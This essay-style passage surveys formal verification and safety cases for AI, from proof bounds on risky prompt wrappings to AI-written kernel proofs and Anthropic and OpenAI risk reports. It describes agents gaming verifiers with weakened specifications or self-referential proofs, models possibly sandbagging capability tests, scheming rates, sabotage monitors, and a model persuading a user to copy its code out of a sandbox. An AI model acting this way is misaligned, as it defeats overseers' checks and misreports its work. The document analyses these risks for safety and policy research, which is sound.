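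BEAVER, the tool that Wadhwa and colleagues built, deals with this by fixing the prompt and exploring the tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A separate program labels each finished answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the acceptable answers have a total probability of 90%, the unacceptable ones 4%, and the unfinished ones 6%. The chance of an unacceptable answer must then be between 4% and 10%, however the unfinished ones end, and further exploration narrows that range.

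The method works on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters because it only has to run the network. The competition tools fail at this scale because they have to reason about a whole range of inputs. But each of the method's guarantees covers only one prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens.

Wadhwa and colleagues get a broader result by sampling prompts. They wrapped requests in instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour and tested the answers for toxic language, insecure code and leaked private information. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the wrappings were risky for every model and every task, meaning that the chance of a bad answer exceeded a set threshold. The result covers only the population of wrappings they sampled from, and a real attacker could use others.

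So far the tool has been better at showing that prompts are risky than that they are safe. On the same budget, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling answers. To show that the risk from one prompt is below one in a million, it would have to classify answers that account for all but a millionth of the probability, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. A regulator could still use a guaranteed minimum for the chance of harm as grounds to reject a model.

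All of these figures depend on the checking program, which can be a simple text match or another AI model. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only relative to the checker the user picks.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Some researchers try to work out how a network produces its answers and use that understanding to shorten a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) applies this approach to very small, single-layer transformers that pick the largest number from a list.

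Running such a model on every possible list would prove how accurate it is. With 64 possible numbers in each of four places, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. That is feasible, but each extra place multiplies the work by 64. If a researcher discovers that the model gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it, a program can check each step separately, assume the worst about anything the researcher's explanation leaves out, and calculate a minimum accuracy without running every list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the method also tests the explanation, because a more faithful one gives a higher minimum for less computation.

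The resulting guarantee is that the network is right on at least some share of inputs, such as 90% of lists. It doesn't identify the inputs the network may get wrong, so it would be of little use if those included the dangerous cases.

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is that small unexplained errors compound. Suppose a model has 50 components, each with an unexplained error that could shift the result by up to 2%. In reality the errors would mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all 50 shifting the result in the same direction. That adds up to 100%, which makes the bound worthless. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, which might well be more informative but would no longer be a guarantee.

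Later researchers have applied the method to models that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and related algebra, and again found that more detailed explanations gave better bounds. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs by hand as the key bottleneck, and explores deriving them from a tool that extracts features from a trained model. In August 2026 *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described this line of work as confined to small models.

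Researchers have proved some properties of the inside of a larger network, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention patterns in the model's first two layers. Attention determines how much each word influences the processing of the others. The certificates show that a pattern seen on one input persists when the input changes very slightly. They don't cover the text the model generates.

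### Proving the answer instead of the model

Another approach is to check a network's individual answers instead of proving anything about the network itself. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes work by Amit and colleagues on self-proving models, which are trained to prove to a fixed checking program that each of their answers is correct.

Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. The model answers 18 and adds that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger.

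The checker's verdict is reliable however big the network is and whoever trained it, because a wrong answer can't pass. The exponential growth in cases doesn't affect that reliability. The model may often fail to find a proof the checker accepts, and then the user gets no answer.

Related techniques can certify that an output came from a particular model, or that a developer trained a model on particular data. These would help with the problem VIPER's buyers had, because a regulator could confirm that the model in use is the one evaluators examined, but they don't establish whether that model behaves well.

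Self-proving models depend on people writing the checker by hand, which they can do for arithmetic or for a program with a formal specification. A law could require a proof with each output when an AI system produces something formal, such as code or a circuit design. Nobody could write such a checker for most medical or political advice. A correct output can also be unsafe. If someone asks how to make a virus more infectious, a correct answer with a valid proof is worse than a wrong one.

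## AI-written proofs and the skills shortage

A law could demand proofs more easily for code than for other AI outputs, because people can write a formal specification for code. The Ministry of Defence demanded such proofs from its suppliers in 1991, when few suppliers employed anyone who could write them. AI systems can now write these proofs, sometimes for an entire operating system, but this solves less of the suppliers' problem than it first appears to.

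### Twenty person-years for one kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving that the C code of a small kernel, seL4, did what its formal specification required. Trustworthy Systems, the group responsible, puts the work at 7,500 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. People wrote the proof by hand, and a computer checked it. It did not cover 1,200 lines of boot code in C and 600 lines of assembly.

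*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the effort at two person-years to design and write the seL4 kernel, eleven to prove it correct and nine to improve the tools. Counting the work on tools, that is 375 lines of proved code per person-year. Sizewell B's reviewers managed about 400 lines per person-year, although the seL4 team had designed its kernel for proof and established much more about it. When the developers added a feature that changed less than 5% of the code, proving the kernel again took about another person-year.

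Few people could have done this work, however much they were paid. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide in 2006, a year after the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete.

The best evidence that the expense brought some benefit comes from HACMS, a programme of DARPA, the American military research agency. Professional attackers first spent six weeks with an ordinary quadcopter and its source code, and learned to take it over in flight. Engineers then rewrote its software with formal tools. The attackers spent another six weeks with the full source code of the new version and could not break in. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of proof, because the original quadcopter had no security and any competent redesign would have helped.

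In a later, more convincing test, engineers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on an unmanned Boeing helicopter to separate the critical software from an unverified camera program. They gave the attackers administrator rights over the camera program's side. The attackers destroyed that program while the quadcopter was flying but could not reach the critical software or disturb the flight. The tests excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware worked correctly.

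Twenty-six years after the 1991 mandate, Fisher and colleagues could still only hope that military buyers would start to require proofs, so that suppliers would acquire the skills and use them for civilian products such as pacemakers. This is the optimistic theory of the mandate.

### Fermat in eleven days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Anthropic reports that in 2026 dozens of agents running its model Claude turned a simplified version of that proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Lean then checked every step. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the agents by occasionally telling them which part to do next. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* contrasts this with a mathematician's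 five-year grant for the same task.

Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform designed by Peng and colleagues, which kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even longer job, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, which mathematicians had relied on for decades. The Z proofs for SHOLIS had likewise exposed faults that reviewers had missed.

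Axiom still needed skilled people. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Of these, 26 did engineering and eight did mathematics, with some overlap. A firm that wanted to copy Axiom would have trouble hiring such people, but far less trouble than finding people to write 43 million lines by hand.

Mathematics also avoids the hardest part of the software problem, which is getting the specification right. Mathematicians agreed long ago on the statement of Fermat's theorem, and a program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's main mathematical library. Developers of a new weapon have no accepted specification to check theirs against.

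### A kernel in 102 days

The closest software equivalent is a proof of xv6, a small teaching kernel not designed for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that the proof took 102 days with the help of AI agents, including the time to build the underlying framework.

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code proved | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
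| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Work on proof and tools | 20 person-years | 102 days, by two authors with AI agents |
| Designed for proof | Yes | No |

If both authors worked on all of those days, they spent 204 person-days, about a twentieth of the time seL4 took. They also succeeded at retrospective verification, which had gone slowly at Sizewell B and which Fisher and colleagues had advised engineers to avoid. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and another in the mathematical model of the processor, which is part of the trusted base. The proof applies to the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

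Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved the whole proof from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean. This suggests that redoing a proof after a change may no longer take person-years, which would matter a great deal for software updated every week.

The seL4 team proved that every call to the kernel finishes, but the xv6 proof doesn't show that programs keep making progress, or that one program can't learn another's data. The saving also depended on expertise. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a program check the proofs, but they designed the specifications and the intermediate layers themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

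Their main theorem shows why that design work mattered. When a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem limits the system's output to those words, the usual prompts and some listed errors. As Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out, a kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem. The remedy is to run xv6 and check that it prints the words.

Other projects needed only ordinary subscriptions to AI services. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes five weeks in which one researcher directed agents all the way from application code to a processor design ready for manufacture. Nobody reviewed the proofs, and the researcher concentrated on deciding what to prove. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (Katsura, 2026) describes a more modest use that required no proofs. An agent wrote specifications for pKVM, a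 program that keeps virtual machines apart, and searched for places where the code broke them. It found four substantial, previously unknown bugs, and every bug it called serious was real. The experiment took less than a month of human work.

### Half the reference answers were wrong

People tend to write up a verified system when the attempt succeeds. Benchmarks count the failures as well, and their results are more mixed.

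AI models do well when somebody else supplies the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three systems for writing verified programs. On a simpler Dafny test, where the model only has to complete the verification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

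*VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 problems described in English. The best model wrote correct code for 97.5% of them, but an adequate specification for only 57% and a valid proof for 14%. It completed the whole task for fewer than 7%.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, got much better results in the same month on CLEVER, a set of 161 smaller problems in Lean. They used agents, which can attempt a proof, read the checker's error message and try again. For each problem, the agent has to:

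1. turn an English description into a formal specification
2. prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference version that a person wrote
3. write a program
4. prove that the program meets the reference specification.

The original evaluation, with a limit of ten minutes, solved one problem. The 2026 agents, which had different time limits, solved up to 59.

Most of the remaining failures came from defects in the problems rather than mistakes by the agents. When the strongest agent first tried to write equivalent specifications, it matched the reference in 59 cases. It attributed 66 mismatches to errors in the reference, 22 to ambiguous descriptions, and nine to its own specification. The full audit judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. On problems without such defects, the agents completed the whole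 task 75% to 96% of the time.

About half of those reference specifications contained mistakes, even though researchers building a verification benchmark had written them for short programming exercises. A ministry writing the specification for a missile system should not assume it would do better.

### The empty list

Suppose a user wants a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification for this task with two conditions:

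- Every element of the result appears in both lists.
- No element appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions. A verifier would therefore certify a program that does nothing useful. The missing condition is that every element found in both lists must appear in the result. The wind alarm could have the same defect. If its specification required the siren to sound above 30 knots but set no rule for lower speeds, a siren that never stopped would pass.

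Lahiri describes a way to catch such gaps before anyone writes a program. For example, if the right answer for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] is [2, 3], the specification should accept that answer and reject altered versions of it.

| Altered answer | Original specification | With the missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
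| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

The original version rejects only half of the wrong answers. In Lahiri's evaluation, automated checks of this kind found five flawed or mislabelled specifications that human reviewers had missed. Someone still has to supply the right answers, and the wrong answers made by altering them have to resemble mistakes that programmers or AI systems actually make.

A specification can also be so strong that correct programs fail it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents get better at code and proofs, the main difficulty becomes turning what people want into the right specification. The results on CLEVER support that.

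### What agents do when told to use formal methods

If a government mandated formal methods today, many suppliers would pass the instruction straight to an AI agent. An experiment from September 2026 gives some idea of what would follow. Agents had to write software for Zstd, a file compression format, under 30 different sets of instructions. Some named a formal tool such as Lean or Verus, some named a style of testing, and one gave no advice. Each set had 160 runs, and hidden tests checked whether the software worked.

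Advising agents to use a formal tool did not clearly work better than giving them no advice, whichever tool it was. The agents mostly wrote ordinary tests, then proved a few facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. One Verus proof assumed that three numbers lay within a certain range and concluded that they did. Agents using Kani, which can check the real code, caught an important bug with it in one run out of 160.

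The result is poor evidence about the tools, since the agents barely used them. It is better evidence about prescriptive rules, because the instructions named a method and the agents complied without improving the product. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also used AI agents and got a verified kernel. The tasks and models were different, but they presumably succeeded largely because they knew which theorems to ask for and kept correcting the agents until they got them.

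Agents can also find ways to pass a verifier without solving the task. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) explains that training that rewards agents for passing the verifier will favour weakened specifications, which are easy to prove, and unchecked assumptions, which let any code pass. The remedy is a program that compares the submitted specification with the original. It allows the agent to add proof steps but not conditions on the inputs, which would make the problem easier. Once such tricks stopped earning rewards, they fell to 0.4% of submissions on one task and nearly zero on two others.

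*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a case in which one agent wrote a formal specification of who could join a clinical trial. A second agent was supposed to write a program to check eligibility, based on its own reading of the same rules, so that a proof would show that the two readings agreed. Instead, the program called the first agent's specification and returned its answer, so the proof succeeded by comparing the specification with itself. An automatic audit caught this, which happened only once across four combinations of models, when a fairly weak model wrote the program.

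### Who audits a specification that an AI wrote

Lahiri argues that only the user can finally say what the user meant. Most users can't read formal notation, so TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, uses examples instead. It generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which they give different answers, and asks the user which answer is right. For the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], it might ask whether the answer should be [2, 2]. A user who replies "no" has settled that repeated elements count once. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short programs, but users need no mathematical training to answer such questions.

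It works less well when nobody can easily see the right answer, or when the danger comes from a situation nobody has thought of. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark based on real reports of software problems, uses AI auditors to look for flaws in the specification. One auditor tries to write a wrong program that the specification accepts, and another looks for a situation in which the specification and the original report disagree. The benchmark's own specifications did well in these checks. When AI models had to write the specifications, the same checks rejected between a third and a half of them, and close to two thirds when the models had to do the whole job.

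However, an auditor can share the author's misreading. Two copies of one AI model probably have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers, whose separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. An audit would be more convincing if it used models from different companies and included people who know the equipment. Random testing, a simple method, has also been surprisingly good at finding faults in AI-written Lean specifications, and ARIA is funding tools that help people spot hidden assumptions.

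### Fewer experts, or different ones

Automating all the proofs for SHOLIS would have saved only 7% of the effort. It would have made a bigger difference to who could do the work. In 1991 a supplier had to hire a firm like Praxis or go without proofs. Today a supplier could leave most of the proofs to AI agents and would mainly need people who can write a good specification.

People who can write specifications are still hard to train, because engineers learn the skill on real projects with experienced colleagues. Experienced people also designed or directed the most impressive work of 2026. There is much less evidence about what a firm without them could achieve, and the Zstd experiment is not encouraging. AI therefore seems to have removed most of the shortage of people who can write proofs, but much of the shortage of people who can write specifications remains.

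Suppliers that hand the proofs over to AI may also miss flaws in the specification. The SHOLIS engineers noticed some flaws while completing proofs that succeeded, and an AI agent working to get proofs past the checker may well not report flaws like these. A mandate could compensate by requiring the supplier to have a person review the specification line by line and to record the questions that person asked the customer.

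A regulator needs very few people to check proofs, because software can rerun them, look for added assumptions and compare the product on sale with the version the supplier proved. It still needs people who can read the theorem and its definitions, and people such as pilots who will ask about conditions such as ice on the sensor. This staff would probably be smaller than serious enforcement of the 1991 rule would have required, and would need to know more about helicopters and less about logic.

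For products that many suppliers make, such as firewalls, the regulator could write one specification, invite people and AI systems to look for flaws in it, and publish the revised version. Each supplier would then have to prove that its product meets the published specification, and a program could confirm that the supplier had not altered the text. One careful audit would serve the whole industry, but an error in the specification would affect every supplier. The record of CLEVER suggests that there would be errors, so the regulator would need a quick way to correct the specification and have suppliers prove their products again.

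The limited evidence about failures in verified software also suggests where the experts should look. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs. According to Fisher and colleagues, the ones in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found no case in which CompCert's verified core produced wrong code. More recently, an AI agent ran a file-compression library with a proof in Lean more than 105 million times. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but found one in the software that runs Lean programs and another flaw in an unverified part of the library. Two examples are far from the failure statistic that Littlewood and Strigini wanted, but in both, the flaws were in the trusted base rather than in the verified code.

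### Verified software around an unverified model

All of these proofs concern things that AI systems wrote, not the AI systems themselves. A checker lets people accept the xv6 proof without trusting Claude, but the proof does not rule out the same model giving a user dangerous advice. A law requiring proofs for AI-written code in critical equipment could therefore be practical well before a law requiring proof that AI models are safe, but it would not achieve the second law's aim.

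Tegmark and Omohundro hope AI systems can rewrite what a neural network has learned as conventional code with a proof. The 2026 successes with AI-written proofs don't show that this is possible, because they began with theorems and programs whose purpose people could already state. Nobody can write such a statement for most of what a language model does.

Verified software can limit what an unverified model can reach, much as seL4 confined the attackers in the helicopter. The xv6 kernel has a sandbox where a user can run any program, and the theorem guarantees that the program can't corrupt the kernel or alter any files except those it received access to at the start. The theorem puts no limit on what the program displays on the screen until the computer restarts. That gap hardly matters for a camera program, but an AI model could use the screen to persuade the user to copy its code outside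 the sandbox and run it there.

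## Safety cases for frontier AI: the goal-based rule in use

A proof can show that a model's programs will stay inside a sandbox, but someone still has to argue that the model is safe to use there. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write such arguments down as safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends them both to companies that regulate themselves and to governments, and cites a 2007 Ministry of Defence document for its definition. The approach that replaced Britain's proof mandate is therefore being tried again, on systems that are much harder to understand than a helicopter.

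### An agent at a water company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, advises that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means.

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent to a water company, whose programmers will use it to maintain the billing software. The main worry is that the agent could get into the computers that run the pumps. The developer might claim that for the next six months this version of the agent, working on billing software at this company, won't cut off anyone's water or make it unsafe to drink. That claim is much more useful than "the agent is safe". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide to setting out such arguments as diagrams, likewise prefers claims that name the conditions of use.

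Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the developer divides it into smaller ones and states a doubt about each.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the skill to attack the pump controls | Security experts coach it through attacks on a copy of the controls, and it fails | Tests | It may have held back, or the experts may have coached it badly |
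| The agent can send the control network only approved messages | Machine-checked proofs about the sandbox and the firewall | Formal proof | An engineer's laptop may connect to both networks |
| A monitor catches harmful code before anyone installs it | Testers plant 300 harmful changes, and the monitor catches them all | Tests | Real sabotage may not resemble the planted changes |
| Staff can run the pumps by hand in an emergency | Drills | Tests and judgement | The drills took place by day, with a full crew |
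| The agent has no other way to cause harm | Water engineers and security specialists review the plan | Judgement | They may have missed something |

The ministry's guide ranks formal proof and repeatable measurement above statistics, statistics above independent review, and review above evidence about the process and the staff. By that ranking, the proof is the best evidence in the table. But if the billing software can close a customer's valve when a bill goes unpaid, the firewall has to let that order through, and the agent could cut off a hospital by sending the order for the wrong customer. The proof would still be valid. A reviewer would need to know how billing works to see the problem, and the guide warns that people find it harder to spot what is missing from an argument than to check what is there.

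The monitor's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the 3/n rule, 300 catches out of 300 show, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor misses at most 1% of such changes. If the agent attempted sabotage once a week for six months, and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23%. The developer therefore also needs evidence that the agent rarely attempts sabotage, which nobody can currently prove about a large network.

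In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, because people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. The AI-written kernel proof of 2026 weakens the case for that doubt, but the verifiers' poor results on small transformers support the authors' expectation about networks. In an AI safety case, proof is mostly useful for claims about the ordinary software around the model.

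Safety engineers call a stated doubt a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a table of defeaters. One entry concerns the top claim, which sets a target of one in 10,000. Nobody has derived that number or assessed how confident a reader should be that the system meets it. This gap is embarrassing, but a regulator needs to know about it. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case did not disclose such gaps when they handed it over.

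### Arguing from the start or at the end

When AISI announced its work on safety cases, existing models lacked the abilities needed for the most severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. A developer could therefore rely on tests showing that a model lacked a dangerous skill. Safety cases for stronger models would need other arguments, so AISI planned to sketch them before those models existed. Its researchers have since written a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, and a sketch of an argument that safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get round them. These are research documents, and AISI does not license products.

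Feakins and colleagues think much of this research uses the term "safety case" without following the method. In the cyberattack template, no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The water company's developer would make the same mistake by concluding that the system can't attack the pumps because it failed against the copy, without explaining why the copy resembles the real controls.

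Their larger complaint is that AI developers tend to wait until a model is finished to test it, then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) also expects work on a safety case to begin early, while a project is still a concept. It calls for reports at five or more points, including before user trials and before the equipment enters service.

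This complaint is fair, but AI developers would find it hard to copy the engine makers. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade affects an engine's strength, but nobody can calculate how a change in training data affects a model's honesty. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer can't remove all knowledge of weapons from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds another kind. Each step is sensible, but the example includes no estimate of how much risk remains.

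The measured effects of such training fall far short of the reliability expected in other industries. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, in which training cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Even after this large improvement, an agent that schemed in 0.5% of a million tasks would still scheme 5,000 times.

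### OpenAI's reviews and its 35 seconds

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

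OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming OpenAI model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. This would partly achieve what Feakins and colleagues wanted, because developers would have to write the safety argument before finishing the model.

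OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. This leaves OpenAI to decide how far below the nuclear standard an acceptable argument can fall.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by company staff, and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. It also sets some fixed rules. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

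An outside inspector could check the halting rule with a stopwatch, but would find it much harder to check whether a review had been rigorous. However, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor orders the halt, and a model could have been misbehaving for weeks before that. The inspector would need the rest of the safety case to know whether 35 seconds is fast enough.

### Anthropic and the factor of two

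Anthropic calls its arguments risk reports. It released a pilot in 2025, together with an internal review and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In the pilot, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

By February 2026 Anthropic's models scored so well on most of the relevant tests, one of the usual kinds of evidence, that those tests could no longer support its claim that the models could not yet automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They probably knew the models as well as anyone, but expert opinion from inside the company is near the bottom of the Ministry of Defence's ranking of evidence.

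The next report appeared in August and ran to 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its classifiers, which filter dangerous content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The mistake resembles one in the Nimrod safety case, which credited a bay with a fire suppression system it did not have, except that Anthropic found its own mistake and published it.

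The report's claim about the speed of research caused more trouble. If AI models speed up the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has suitable safeguards, so Anthropic's policy sets a threshold. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI.

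Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

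In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought the public evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

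The estimates show how hard it was to settle the question:

- In METR's main analysis, benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).
- Under other reasonable assumptions the answer ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.
- Anthropic's staff, voting informally with emoji, thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

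The last figure measures something different, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for a training run. But even the other figures are so uncertain that the true value could be above or below the threshold of two. Anthropic had set a precise threshold for a quantity that nobody could measure precisely, so the decision still depended on Anthropic's own judgement.

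### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, a technology site, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A framework describes a process, so a developer can comply without publishing a full argument that a particular model is safe.

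The European Union comes closer to requiring a safety case. Developers can sign its Code of Practice to show compliance with the EU AI Act. As published in July 2025, the code requires a Safety and Security Model Report that justifies in detail why the model's remaining risks are acceptable. Developers have to reassess these reports at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. That would fit the water company's six-month claim well. But a model can go on sale without a regulator accepting the justification first, whereas the Ministry of Defence can refuse equipment with a poor safety case.

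In May OpenAI (2026) published a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to models that only OpenAI's staff use, if the danger is that a model might get round human oversight. How the framework treats internal models matters because a model can spend months helping to build its successor before the public hears of it. Brinsa notes that the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees was one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment.

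The US federal government has no equivalent law yet. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled but could move when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

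### What Amodei asks for

Amodei bases the proposed law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

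None of the five requires proof. Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that good choices can make them very small. The risk assessments are goal-based, because the developer must make an argument and outsiders can test it. The waiting period is prescriptive, because it applies however good the developer's argument is. An official could enforce it by checking dates, provided the law defined "much stronger" in a way developers couldn't dispute.

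A company that already writes risk reports and hosts evaluators could comply with most of this plan more easily than its rivals. That advantage doesn't make the plan wrong, and the waiting period would burden Anthropic too. But Congress should ask people who don't sell models how much evidence is enough.

### Who marks the work

OpenAI's leaders decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic wrote the threshold, the argument and the public summary itself. Defence suppliers were in a better position because they at least had a customer with its own safety staff.

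The shortage of agreed standards makes it harder for outsiders to object. Feakins and colleagues point out that car makers can derive their safety requirements from an international standard, while AI developers have no equivalent. The usual risk formula, which combines probability with severity, is little help with a possible existential catastrophe, because if the severity is effectively infinite, no probability above zero is acceptable. British regulation avoids this problem by weighing the cost of further precautions against their benefit, but an AI developer doing so would be weighing its own lost sales against a danger to everyone else.

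Reviewers also lack access. METR's staff based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a veto can make reviewers cautious even if nobody uses it.

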